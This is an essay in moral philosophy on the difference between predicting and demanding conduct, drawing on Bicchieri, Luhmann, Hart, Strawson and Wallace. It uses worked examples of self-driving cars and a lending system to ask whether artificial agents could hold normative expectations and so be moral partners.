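# Normative and Empirical Expectations: What Moral Partners Must Be Able to Expect, and Whether Artificial Agents Could

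## Two ways of expecting something of someone

In moral philosophy, expecting something of a person can mean believing that they will do it or holding them to doing it. The difference is easy to miss because English uses one verb for both, and the two mostly go together in daily life. It matters for accounts of trust, promising and blame, and philosophers have more recently begun to ask which kind of expectation a machine could have.

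Two ordinary failures bring it out. A passenger waits for the 9:10 train, which comes at 9:40. Someone moving house waits for a friend who promised to help carry boxes, and the friend never comes. Both people had made a prediction, and both predictions turned out false, but only the friend let anyone down. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, draws the same contrast between a friend who fails to turn up for a house move and a computer that breaks down in the middle of a piece of writing. The friend betrays trust, while the breakdown only frustrates reliance. (The passenger may well be angry too. But the sensible target of that anger is the railway company, which published a timetable and sold a ticket, and not the train.)

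An *empirical expectation*, also called a predictive or statistical expectation, is a belief about what an agent will do, often with a probability attached. A *normative expectation* is the attitude of holding an agent to a standard, so that a breach counts as a wrong or a failing and not only as a surprise. Margaret Urban Walker uses this distinction to explain what trusting a person involves that trusting a bridge does not. According to Wilburn's review of *Moral Repair*, Walker holds that people who trust one another expect each other to behave as they should, which goes beyond predicting that something will happen.

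The word "standard" excludes mere wishes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes norms as standards by which an action is right or wrong regardless of anyone's preferences. Basu makes the related point in *The Ethics of Expectations* that if a teacher's expectation that students do the reading before class were only a desire, the students would have no reason to care about it.

Standards need not be moral. *Normative expectations in epistemology* (Goldberg, 2021) lists professional and institutional expectations, and the expectations of friends, alongside moral ones. A patient can hold a surgeon to knowing the current literature, and a surgeon who doesn't know it has failed as a surgeon, even if no patient has been harmed yet.

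Philosophers also disagree about whether every moral expectation is an obligation. According to *Taking Demands Out of Blame*, R. Jay Wallace treats "moral expectation", "moral demand" and "moral obligation" as interchangeable. Gregory Mellema argues in *The Expectations of Morality* that a person can be morally expected to do things they have no obligation to do. Returning a favour is a plausible example. Nobody can demand it, but a person who never returns favours has still fallen short somehow. The definition above fits both views because it covers failings as well as wrongs. Promises and debts are still clearer examples, because they plainly involve a demand.

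Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, also distinguishes empirical from normative expectations, but she uses the second term differently, which causes confusion. Her empirical expectations are the familiar kind. They concern how people do and will behave in a certain type of situation, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild* explains. Her normative expectations are beliefs about what *other people* think one ought to do. These are second-order normative beliefs, and they are about a matter of fact. An employee may know that everyone in the office thinks emails deserve an answer at midnight, yet hold nobody to it. That employee has a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense but not in the sense defined above. The difference matters for machines, because a system that predicts which conduct people approve of may have something like Bicchieri's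 normative expectations through prediction alone.

### Four combinations

The two attitudes vary independently, and all four combinations turn up in ordinary life.

People often both predict an action and demand it. For example, a colleague who has repaid every previous loan borrows twenty pounds until Friday. The lender believes the colleague will repay the money and also holds them to doing so.

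People also predict a great deal that they do not demand. *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier's influential 1986 article, uses the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had Kant slept in one morning, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. We can therefore rely on a person in the same way we rely on a train, so the contrast between the train and the friend is not simply one between things and people. The philosopher Katherine Hawley, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, gives a domestic example. Her partner might come to rely on her to make dinner every night, while knowing that she has made no commitment to do so and would dislike having it treated as a matter of trust. If she does not make dinner one night, her partner goes hungry but has no grounds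 to feel betrayed.

People can also demand something of someone without predicting that they will do it. A known liar still owes others the truth, so someone who asks the liar where the money went may put the chance of an honest answer at one in ten, check the bank statements beforehand, and still have grounds for complaint if the answer is false. Basu offers a linguistic test for this combination. A teacher can say without contradiction, "I expect the students to do the reading, but I don't believe they will." The same sentence about tomorrow's rain sounds absurd, because "expect" there can only report a prediction, which the speaker then denies. Basu's other example is a friend who is always late. One can arrange to meet the friend at nine and hold them to that time while fully believing that they will still be in bed.

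Finally, we neither predict nor demand most of what strangers could do for us. Nobody caught in the rain thinks a passer-by is likely to hand over an umbrella, or would demand it. If a passer-by does, gratitude is appropriate because the recipient had no claim to the umbrella.

In a footnote, Basu doubts that anyone can expect students to do the reading without at all anticipating that they will. If a teacher plans every lesson on the assumption that no student has read anything, it becomes odd to say that the teacher still expects the reading. Basu has a point, since people do say of a hopeless case, "I no longer expect anything of him." But the doubt seems to concern the word "expect" more than the attitude. If the questioner's confidence in the liar drops from one in ten to zero, the next lie will be no surprise, but the questioner will still have a right to the truth and can still object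 and ask for an apology. Giving up on a person and no longer objecting seems to be a further step, which low odds do not force anyone to take.

### What a normative expectation contains

The person moving house who holds the friend to the promise about the boxes thinks the friend should come on Saturday and carry things. They usually also have a view about what the friend deserves afterwards. Telech (2018) calls it a commonplace that blameworthy agents deserve blame and praiseworthy agents deserve praise, so a friend who came deserves thanks and one who couldn't be bothered deserves reproach. The person moving also thinks the friend owes *them* in particular the help, or failing that an explanation. Walker has this last element in mind in *Moral Repair* when describing a community in good moral order as one with "reciprocal expectations by which their members measure what is due to each other".

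One of these contents can hold when the other does not. Suppose the friend set out on Saturday morning and a car hit them on the way. The friend did not do what they had promised, and may well want to make it up later, but they deserve no blame. Karen Jones, another philosopher of trust whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, points out that a person can accidentally fail to do what others trusted them to do, and that a feeling of betrayal would be out of place.

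A third party can also expect someone to act as they should without thinking of the action as owed to them. Hawley describes a girl whose friend promises to take her home from a party, and the girl's parent, who relies on that promise. The parent can hold the friend to it and think badly of the friend for leaving early. But the friend made the promise to the daughter, so she is the one who could release the friend from it by deciding to stay the night, and she has first claim to an apology if the friend forgets her. The parent's expectation is still normative, but it lacks the thought "you owed this to me", or includes it only in a weaker form.

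Simple devices can already imitate parts of a normative expectation. A speed camera detects departures from a standard, and a fine follows, but nobody supposes that drivers owe the camera anything or that it has a view about what they deserve. So anyone who attributes normative expectations to a machine has to specify which contents of those expectations the machine has. A system that detects breaches and triggers penalties may have none of them. Many philosophers treat resentment as the mark of a normative expectation. Resentment goes with the thought that someone owed something to oneself, which is also the content hardest to attribute to a camera.

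### Partners, patients and agents

A *moral partner* is a being with whom one can have mutual obligations, so that each side can make claims on the other and answer the other's claims. Moral agency and moral patiency are related, more common terms. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021), a study of how people perceive social robots, explains moral agency as the capacity to be and do good or bad, and moral patiency as the extent to which an entity is an object of moral concern. A *moral patient* is therefore a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can hold anyone to account.

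An infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls it the commonsense view that infants have the highest moral status. On this view they matter for their own sake, and on most non-utilitarian accounts an adult who mistreats an infant wrongs the infant itself. Yet an infant cannot make a promise, object to a broken one, or answer anyone else's objection, so other people have to press its claims.

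An adult stranger can do all of this. Baier notes that people who ask for directions in a foreign city trust strangers not to misdirect them, and think they should not misdirect anyone who asks them. This trust doesn't depend on friendship or a contract. Each person can claim honest directions from the other and can answer for failing to give them, which is enough to make them partners in the sense meant here.

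A company is a harder case. It can break contracts and poison rivers, and people hold it responsible when it does, which is why many philosophers count companies as moral agents of some kind. Few would say that a company matters for its own sake, as an infant does. It is less clear whether a company is a moral partner. It makes claims when it sends invoices and goes to court, but it does so through employees and lawyers, and one could argue that only they expect anything. If sending an invoice is enough to make a claim, then the company counts as a partner, and it becomes hard to exclude sufficiently capable software. But if making a claim means *holding* the other side to a standard, we still need to know who or what does the holding.

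### The two questions

This disagreement over the company raises the question of whether a moral partner must hold normative expectations, or whether it is enough to predict well, keep agreements and respond sensibly when others break them. A second question is whether an artificial agent could hold normative expectations at all. Anyone who thinks that partners must hold them, and that machines cannot, has to conclude that machines cannot be moral partners. Someone could resist that conclusion either by requiring less of partners or by arguing that machines can do more than predict.

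An artificial agent here is a system that represents its surroundings, predicts what will happen, and chooses actions by some measure of value. This description follows the philosopher Peter Railton, who gives self-driving cars and automated trading systems as examples in an interview with Katrien Devolder (2022). Such an agent need not be conscious or have feelings.

It does guarantee empirical expectations. Railton adds that such systems typically maximise something like expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which an agent cannot compute without estimating what others will do. It is much less clear whether such an agent could have normative expectations, and one of Railton's examples illustrates the difficulty. An artificial agent that trades in financial markets builds up some money of its own and lends part of it to a person, who promises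 to repay it and then doesn't. Railton thinks that cooperation with machines does not depend on their having feelings, and he considers the failure to repay unfair to the lender, which handed over the money "on the expectation that you would repay".

But which kind of expectation did the system have? Suppose it lent £1,000 against a promise of £1,100, put the chance of repayment at 95 per cent, and counted on getting nothing back otherwise. The expected repayment is 0.95 × £1,100, or £1,045, so the loan was a good bet even with the risk of default priced in. When this borrower defaults, the system lowers its estimate of them and charges more next time. A human lender could do the same sums and make the same adjustments, and would still think that the borrower had done something wrong and owed them the money. It isn't obvious what would have to be true of the system for it to think so too,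 or whether the borrower's debt to it depends on its being able to.

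## How a normative expectation differs from a prediction

When a borrower defaults, a human lender can revise the odds of repayment and still hold the borrower to the debt. Many philosophers explain this second response through resentment. An explanation that didn't involve emotion would be useful because it would let us look for normative expectations in a machine without first settling whether machines feel anything. Bicchieri's theory of social norms offers one such explanation, based on what people believe about each other's demands. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann offers another, based on what people do with an expectation after someone disappoints it.

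### Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm through the beliefs and preferences of the people who live under it. Take a rule, such as "return favours", and a type of situation in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone can gain from cooperation. The rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to such situations, and prefer to follow it on condition that they have two expectations:

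- an empirical expectation that enough other people follow the rule in such situations
- a normative expectation that enough other people expect them to follow it too

Some people also need to believe that others may reward or punish them. A review of *Norms in the Wild* (2016) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions people who share because they expect others to gossip about them or exclude them from later exchanges if they don't.

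For a social norm, the preference has to be conditional. Someone who brushes their teeth every morning would carry on if everyone else stopped, so brushing is a habit and not a social norm. Moral norms are also unconditional, at least in principle. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, points out that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but a soldier who kills prisoners cannot excuse it by saying the other soldiers did the same.

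On this definition, a norm can exist without anyone visibly following it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to repay. They would have had no reason to work in the dark without a norm of reciprocity, yet an observer who only counted returned favours would conclude that they had no such norm.

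Bicchieri also writes the theory as a utility function. In a two-player game it comes to this:

utility = own material payoff − k × (the loss that a breach of the norm causes its victim)

The constant *k* is zero or higher and measures how sensitive a player is to the norm. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In Bicchieri's example, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The norm requires each player to cooperate if the other does. Defecting against a cooperator costs the victim 2, so the defector's utility is 4 − 2*k*. If *k* is greater than 1, that is worse than the 2 from cooperating. With *k* = 2, a player's utilities are as follows (material payoffs in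 brackets where they differ):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2 | −4 (0) |
| Defect | 0 (4) | 1 |

The norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other. With these numbers, a norm-follower does better by cooperating only if the probability that the other player will cooperate is above 5/7, or about 0.71. (The threshold approaches one half only as *k* becomes very large, though Bicchieri gives it as one half.) If the other player then defects, the norm-follower reassesses the probability and may go back to defecting.

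The −4 is the closest thing in this model to a grievance. The cheated cooperator gets no money and loses a further 4 for being the victim of a breach. But Bicchieri describes sensitivity to a norm as a dislike of breaking it and of being the victim when someone else does. An engineer could write the same function into a self-driving car. The car would then avoid committing breaches, and avoid situations where it was likely to suffer them, without needing to regard anyone's conduct as unjustified.

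### What others do and what others approve

The preference depends on two expectations, which can conflict, as in a town where everyone condemns bribery but still pays bribes. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) studied this kind of conflict in *Do the right thing* using the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, decides how to divide some money with another, who has no say.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the experimenters gave different groups of dictators different information. One group learned that most participants in another session had been generous, and a second learned that most had been selfish. Two more groups learned what earlier participants had said one *ought* to do, with one group hearing a generous answer and the other a selfish one. The remaining groups received both kinds of information.

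When the messages did not conflict, both kinds influenced the dictators' expectations and choices. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the message about what people had done made a difference. *Do the Right Thing* also reports a statistical analysis in which dictators' beliefs about what other dictators would do predicted their own choices. Their beliefs about what other dictators approved of had no significant effect after controlling for the first kind of belief.

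Approval can still matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an experiment by Schram and Charness (2015) in which dictators heard what a group of uninvolved participants thought they ought to do, and this affected their choices. Those dictators had no evidence that other people were ignoring the advice, so the two results are compatible. People may go along with what others approve of until they learn that hardly anyone acts on it.

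*Words or deeds?* (Xiao and Bicchieri, 2012) reports a later experiment in which dictators could choose which information to see. When information was free, most looked at some, and they were equally likely to choose information about behaviour or approval. But more than 80% would not pay even a very small amount for either. So a person may break a norm without having checked what others do or think.

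All of this concerns what motivates the person who has to comply. A dictator who keeps the money after hearing that most others kept theirs may still believe that a decent person would have shared it. More importantly, the analysis used dictators' beliefs about what *other dictators* approved of. It did not consider what the recipient demanded, although the recipient, if anyone, had a claim to a fair share. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about approval can be weak motives, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone was holding the dictators to a standard.

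### A belief about demands is still a belief

Bicchieri's normative expectations are second-order beliefs, so they can be true or false, and one can collect evidence for them and give them a probability. Bicchieri even allows that such an expectation might be "just an empirical belief". A person who has always followed a rule may believe only that others predict they will follow it again. On the more demanding reading, the person believes that others consider them obliged to follow it, but this is still a belief about what other people think.

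Experimenters can measure normative expectations by having people predict each other's answers. In a procedure described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Krupka and Weber (2013) asked participants how socially appropriate various actions were and rewarded them for matching the most common answer. A participant's own view of fairness helps only as a clue to what others will say. A statistical model trained on enough earlier answers could do very well at this task without holding anyone to a standard.

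People can also use their knowledge of a demand to get around it. In another experiment from the same entry, Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) used a version of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. The proposer could choose an even split of $5 each, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants believed that the majority considered both the even split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders would know that they had used it. In another condition, responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether a given division came from it, and the most common choice was to take the $8. Proposers knew what others considered fair in both conditions, but in the second they could ignore it and let responders think the coin had decided.

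A whole group can have normative expectations in Bicchieri's sense when nobody in it makes the demand. Bicchieri describes a community in which most women dislike wearing a veil and do not think anyone ought to wear one. Each of them believes the others regard it as a religious duty, so they all wear it, and each takes the others' veils as evidence of conviction. Conversely, an early abolitionist in a slave-owning town could hold the neighbours to a standard while knowing that almost nobody there agreed with it.

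One response is to build people's own attitudes into the definition of a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013) count a principle as a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of members themselves have normative attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this. On this definition, wearing the veil is not a norm in a community where almost nobody thinks that women ought to wear it, however widespread the practice is.

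In a society made up entirely of predictors, nobody would demand anything, so an accurate predictor would expect no demands. Bicchieri's normative expectations therefore seem to depend on someone having normative expectations in the sense of demands, or on people wrongly believing that someone does.

Bicchieri comes close to the missing attitude when she distinguishes recognising that a punishment is legitimate from noticing that violations are punished. A motorist can know how often the police stop speeding cars without thinking they are right to do it. But in Bicchieri's theory, accepting other people's expectations as legitimate is only one reason for following a norm, alongside fear and the desire to please. She thinks a norm can survive where nobody is watching only if a critical number of people accept those expectations as legitimate, though her definition doesn't require any particular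 person to do so.

### Two cars at a junction

Suppose two self-driving cars, A and B, meet every morning at a junction where no sign gives either priority. Their owners have agreed that the cars will take turns going first. The car that goes first gets a payoff of 3, and the car that goes second gets 2 because of the delay. If both wait, each gets 0, and if they collide, each gets −10.

Let *p* be the probability that B waits. If A goes, its expected payoff is 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is 13*p* − 10. If A waits, it gets 0 when B also waits and 2 when B goes, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*). Going is better when 13*p* − 10 > 2(1 − *p*), which is when *p* > 0.8.

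A keeps its estimate of *p* as a Beta distribution, a standard way of turning a record of successes and failures into a probability. The distribution's two numbers count how often B has yielded on A's turns and how often it hasn't, and the mean is the first number divided by their sum. A starts with Beta(9,1). Then B cuts in on two of A's turns, each time while A is still far enough away to brake.

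| | A's belief | Mean | Payoff from going | Payoff from waiting | A's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | Beta(9,1) | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.20 | Go |
| After one cut-in | Beta(9,2) | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Go |
| After two cut-ins | Beta(9,3) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | Wait |

Waiting is sensible, and a careful human driver would wait too. But A's new belief doesn't represent the fact that B took A's turn. A would have made the same update if B had slid across the junction on ice. A uses the agreement to alternate only to determine which mornings to count.

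The omission becomes more obvious if B keeps cutting in. After eighteen more cut-ins, A's belief is Beta(9,21), with a mean of 0.3. A now correctly predicts that B will go first on A's mornings, so nothing is wrong as far as its forecasts are concerned. A human driver would also have learned to brake, but would still think that B had no right to any of those twenty turns and that the next one would be as much of a breach as the first.

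Adding Bicchieri's second-order beliefs to A would not fix this. A could estimate that 95% of road users disapprove of cutting in, and that might help it predict B's behaviour better, but it would then have two forecasts, one about B and one about public opinion.

### Keeping an expectation after a disappointment

In *A Sociological Theory of Law*, first published in German in 1972, Luhmann (2014) distinguishes cognitive from normative expectations by how people react to disappointment. People revise a cognitive expectation when events disappoint it, but keep a normative expectation when someone disappoints it. *Legal Function from the Perspective of Luhmann's Social System Theory* describes the normative attitude as a counterfactual attitude of "not learning". A shopkeeper who has been robbed may learn something about the neighbourhood and buy a better lock, but still expect of the neighbours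 that they leave the stock alone.

After B cuts in, car A has to revise its forecast of what B will do. If it kept believing that B would yield 90% of the time, it would soon have a collision. The expectation that A keeps, like the shopkeeper's, must therefore be something it can hold while its forecast changes, such as the view that on A's mornings B is supposed to wait.

Legal systems maintain normative expectations on a large scale, even when people violate them. A court that hears a thousand burglary cases learns that burglary is common but does not conclude that it is allowed. Rottleuthner notes that Luhmann applies the distinction between the cognitive and the normative to the legal system as well as to expectations. A driver who complains alone about a car that keeps cutting in may eventually give up, but courts and their procedures for declaring acts legal or illegal make normative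 expectations more stable than individuals can alone.

Cordero (2020), in *The Negative Dialectics of Law*, stresses the tension between law's role in stabilising normative expectations and its role in helping people transform institutions. Legal change is compatible with Luhmann's account, because a normative expectation can change for many reasons, as long as the breach alone does not cancel it. For example, a parliament can legalise something that used to be a crime, but committing a burglary does not make burglary legal.

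The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a related distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines an observer who has watched a traffic light for some time and can say that traffic will probably stop when it turns red. The observer treats the red light as a sign of what drivers will do. Most of the drivers treat it as a reason to stop, and as a ground for criticising anyone who drives through it. Hart calls this the internal aspect of rules. People who take this attitude treat a pattern of behaviour as a common standard, criticise departures from it, including their own, and accept that such criticism is justified. Hart did not think that they need to have any special feelings about the rule, so his account also does not require emotion. Car A's belief about B is the same kind of belief as the observer's.

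Luhmann's criterion is much easier to satisfy than Hart's. It is also easier to apply, because one only has to see whether an expectation changes after a disappointment.

### A forecaster, a thermostat and a deterrer

A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain every morning during a drought, and still does so after thirty dry days, has kept an expectation despite repeated disappointment. That meets Luhmann's criterion, but it is only a bad forecast. Nobody thinks that the sky has failed to do what it should, and the forecaster has no standard by which the *event* could be at fault. A railway timetable provides such a standard, while a log of arrivals does not. If both list a train at 9:10 and it comes at 9:40, the log is wrong, but the timetable is still correct and the train is late. A forecast is like the log in this respect, so the forecaster should have revised it to fit the weather.

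A thermostat with a fixed set point comes closer to having a normative expectation. If the set point is 20 degrees and the room falls to 17, the thermostat keeps the set point and turns on the heating, as it should if 20 degrees is the standard. But the room has done nothing wrong, because it can't recognise 20 degrees as a standard or try to keep to it. A normative expectation needs an addressee, someone who can take the standard as a reason to act. Excuses matter for the same reason. A driver who learns that B slid on ice will usually drop the complaint while still wanting B to wait next time. The thermostat responds in the same way whether the cold comes from the weather or from someone who carelessly left a window open.

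Suppose car A can also sanction B. After B cuts in, A can block B's path for a while at their next meeting, but A loses 1 unit of value by doing so. If this raises the chance that B yields on A's mornings from 0.75 back to 0.9, the expected value of such a morning to A rises from 0.5 to 1.7. That gain of 1.2 outweighs the loss the next time A's turn comes round. A keeps its policy however often B cuts in, and it directs the sanction at an agent that can respond. To an observer, this looks a lot like holding B to the agreement.

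But A sanctions B only because doing so raises A's own payoff. If B is moving to another city tomorrow, blocking B would lower A's payoff by 1 and gain nothing, so A does not do it. A human driver might not do it either, but would still have a complaint. The difference is clearer on mornings when it is B's turn to go first. A then goes second and gets 2, but would get 3 if it could frighten B into giving up those turns as well. Given enough mornings to make up for the loss from punishing, A has the same reason to punish B for taking B's turns as for taking A's. A treats the breach as evidence about what B will do, and the sanction as a way to change that. It therefore lacks the thought that the breach is the *ground* for the sanction.

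(People often punish in order to deter, and this doesn't show that they lack normative expectations. A council may set parking fines purely by their effect on drivers while also believing that drivers shouldn't block the ambulance bay. The deterrer has nothing like that second belief.)

This can be hard to detect from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defection has to serve as both the offence and its punishment. Someone who sees A block B on only one morning at the junction can't tell whether A is enforcing the agreement or breaking it. We would have to vary the circumstances to see whether A leaves B alone when B takes its own turn, even if bullying would benefit A, and whether A treats a skid on ice differently from a deliberate cut-in. We would also have to see whether A, after cutting in on B, gives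 a turn back and accepts B's blocking as fair.

An engineer could probably build a car that passed all of these tests. It would behave much as Hart's rule-followers do, including criticising its own breaches, and it might have no feelings at all. One could still doubt that it *accepts* the rule, since the engineer chose the rule and the tests only cover behaviour. Hart's account also leaves out, even for human drivers, the fact that the turn belonged to A. Any bystander who accepts the practice of taking turns can criticise B for cutting in, but only A could give up the turn, just as only the daughter in Hawley's example could release her friend from the promise.

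## Why resentment and indignation mark a normative expectation

Hart's rule-followers can criticise a driver for jumping a red light without feeling anything in particular. But a driver whose turn someone else has taken usually feels resentment. The idea that resentment marks a normative expectation goes back to *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture on free will by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson.

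### The demand for good will

Pessimists, as Strawson called them, thought that nobody could deserve blame if determinism is true, that is, if earlier events settle everything people do. Optimists answered that blame and punishment would still be worth having because they improve behaviour. Strawson thought this was the wrong sort of reason. (It is also the only reason car A had for blocking car B at the junction.)

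Strawson looked at how people respond when they deal with each other directly. Suppose someone treads on your hand. It may hurt just as much whether they were trying to help you or acting out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you won't resent the clumsiness. Gratitude works similarly. You thank a neighbour who clears the snow from your path to spare you the trouble, but not one who happens to shift it while looking for a lost glove. Strawson used the term *reactive attitudes* for these responses to the good or ill will that people show.

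According to Strawson, these attitudes rest on an "expectation of, and demand for" a certain degree of good will from others, or at least the absence of ill will and indifferent disregard. The phrase includes both kinds of expectation, but the demand matters more, since people resent even ill will they predicted. How much good will people demand depends on the relationship. They demand more from a brother than from a stranger on the bus.

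### Excuses and exemptions

*Excuses* such as "He didn't mean to", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative" make resentment subside. Someone who accepts an excuse still makes the same demand of the person who caused the injury, but concludes that the injury did not violate it. A man who is pushed can tread on your hand while having all the regard for you that you could ask for.

Later writers call "He's only a child" an *exemption*. A two-year-old who stamps on your hand may well have meant to, so you cannot conclude that he showed you good will after all. Instead, you give up, or at least soften, your demand for it. Strawson puts severe mental illness and compulsive behaviour in the same group. He also mentions "He wasn't himself", for someone under unusual strain, but says little about it.

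A forecaster could treat the excuse "He was pushed" and the exemption "He is two" as the same kind of information, much as car A would have treated a skid on ice like a cut-in. The distinction matters only if you want to know whether someone failed to meet a demand, and whether the demand applied to them at all.

Someone who accepts an exemption moves towards what Strawson calls the objective attitude, or *objective stance*. In this stance, one sees a person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson says it can include fear, pity and some kinds of love. A nurse may be fond of a patient with dementia who hits out, and still stay out of his reach. But the stance excludes resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. Strawson says of someone we see only in this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". We can also negotiate with such a person, but we can only pretend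 to reason with them. The *participant stance* is the ordinary attitude of someone involved in a relationship, who can quarrel, make up and feel grateful.

People sometimes take the objective stance towards ordinary adults as well, out of curiosity, as a matter of policy, or as a rest from the strains of involvement. A woman who is tired of arguing with her brother may begin to handle him, ringing only before noon and avoiding the subject of money. Strawson thinks people can't do this for long, and certainly not with everyone. This is a large part of his answer to the pessimists. Determinism would not show that everyone who causes an injury has an excuse, or that everyone is abnormal, and he finds it practically inconceivable that people would give up ordinary relationships altogether because of a theory.

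The psychological claim may be too strong, but the connection between demand and resentment doesn't depend on it. If the woman succeeds in seeing her brother purely as something to handle, she will stop both resenting him and demanding anything of him.

### Wallace's definition

R. Jay Wallace turned this connection into a definition in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). To hold someone to an expectation is

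- to be susceptible to resentment, indignation or guilt if they breach it, or
- to believe that one of these emotions would be appropriate if they did.

(Guilt is there because people also hold themselves to expectations.)

The word "susceptible" makes this a definition of a standing attitude. On the Friday before the move, the person with the boxes already holds the friend to the promise, because they would resent it if the friend stayed in bed. They are not angry, because the friend has done nothing wrong yet.

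A definition based on susceptibility alone would leave out too many people. Wallace describes a charming colleague who has lied and cheated. One may be sure that the colleague did wrong and still be unable to feel resentment because the colleague is such good company. Exhaustion and distance can have the same effect. The second half of the definition covers these cases, since one can believe that resentment would be appropriate without being able to feel it.

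The belief alone wouldn't be enough either. A five-year-old who resents his brother for taking the bigger slice of cake is holding him to an expectation, but has probably never considered when an emotion is appropriate. The first half of the definition is also needed to cover some adults who feel guilty about things they consider harmless.

Wallace's list of emotions is much shorter than Strawson's, which includes gratitude, hurt feelings and some kinds of love. In *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence* (2024), a draft chapter from a later book, Wallace explains that resentment, indignation and guilt all have the character of "angry disapprobation". The shorter list suits a definition of demands, because someone can be hurt that an old friend didn't invite them to a wedding while accepting that the friend was free to invite whoever they liked.

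### What resentment represents

Resentment often comes with other unpleasant emotions, but each involves a different view of the situation. Suppose a man promises the tenant upstairs that he will stop burning rubbish on his balcony. A week later, smoke fills the tenant's flat shortly before friends are due for dinner. The tenant may feel several of these emotions at once, and each would go away if the tenant learned something different.

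| Emotion | What it represents | News that would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disappointment | The evening will be worse than the tenant had hoped | The friends would rather eat out anyway |
| Frustration | Something is stopping the tenant from airing the flat | The wind has changed |
| Fear | The building may catch fire | The fire is already out |
| Resentment | The neighbour has disregarded what he owed the tenant | The smoke came from a fault in his oven |

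Learning that an oven fault caused the smoke removes the resentment, even though the flat is as smoky as before. If the neighbour did burn rubbish, a change in the wind solves the practical problem, but the resentment remains. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi's 2020 book on Strawson, accordingly classes disappointment and frustration as objective attitudes, and resentment and feelings of betrayal as reactive ones.

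Plain anger is harder to separate from resentment. A tenant who can't open a jammed window may swear at it and hit the frame. This anger has a target, but the tenant doesn't see the window as having neglected anything, and the anger will probably pass once the window opens. Strawson lists anger among the attitudes that the objective stance excludes, but he presumably meant anger at a person for how they have behaved, which is already close to resentment.

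Resentment also involves an interpretation of what someone did. *Taking Demands Out of Blame* quotes the philosopher Gary Watson's example of people who resent being jostled in a crowd. Watson says they see the other person's behaviour as rude, contemptuous or heedless, and so as contrary to a basic demand for reasonable regard.

It is less clear whether resentment responds to the poor regard or to the breach. The two usually go together, but a man can despise his sister and still repay the money she lent him in full and on time. She may well be hurt if she finds out what he thinks of her, but she has no complaint about the loan. Wallace notes that people tend not to blame others who have not violated an obligation to them.

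Luck also complicates the question of what resentment responds to. Two drivers look at their phones on the same bend, and one of them hits a cyclist. Both showed the same disregard for cyclists, but the driver who hit one will meet much more resentment, and only that driver has an injured person to apologise to. Wallace suggests that the outcome may affect the wrong itself, if an apology repairs the wrong that one person did to another. If so, resentment responds to what has happened between particular people, and the offender's attitude is only part of that.

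### What the wrongdoer deserves and owes

People who resent someone usually think the wrong calls for some further response. On one view, they think the wrongdoer deserves to suffer for it. Strawson says that resentment and indignation involve a partial and temporary withdrawal of good will, which makes people less concerned to spare the offender suffering. This troubled Watson, because if holding people responsible involves a desire for retribution, then anyone who has doubts about retribution should also have doubts about responsibility.

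Wallace rejects the idea that anger by its nature includes a desire to harm its target. Resentment does come between people and is unpleasant to receive. But on Wallace's account, the wrongdoer owes something, whatever they may also deserve, and resentment disposes the injured party to protest and to call on the wrongdoer to account for what they did. This may lead to an acknowledgement, an apology and some attempt to make amends.

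We can compare the two views by asking what would satisfy someone who resents a wrong. Suppose the friend who stayed in bed on moving day comes home to a flooded kitchen. The friend has now suffered, and the person who carried the boxes alone might briefly enjoy the news, but that person still has a complaint. If the friend instead turns up on Sunday, admits there was no good reason for staying in bed and spends the day putting up shelves, most of the resentment will go. Wallace therefore seems closer to the truth about everyday wrongs. This is less obvious for serious wrongs, since the victim of an assault may receive a sincere apology and still think the attacker deserves prison.

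### Indignation on behalf of strangers

Indignation is evidence that resentment is more than the protection of one's own interests with moral language added. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* gives reactive attitudes a general form in which each is *x*'s reaction to the quality of *y*'s will toward *z*, as *x* perceives it. In resentment, *x* and *z* are the same person, because I react to how you treated me. In guilt, *x* and *y* are the same, because I react to how I treated you. In a typical case of indignation, all three are different people, because I react to how you treated someone else.

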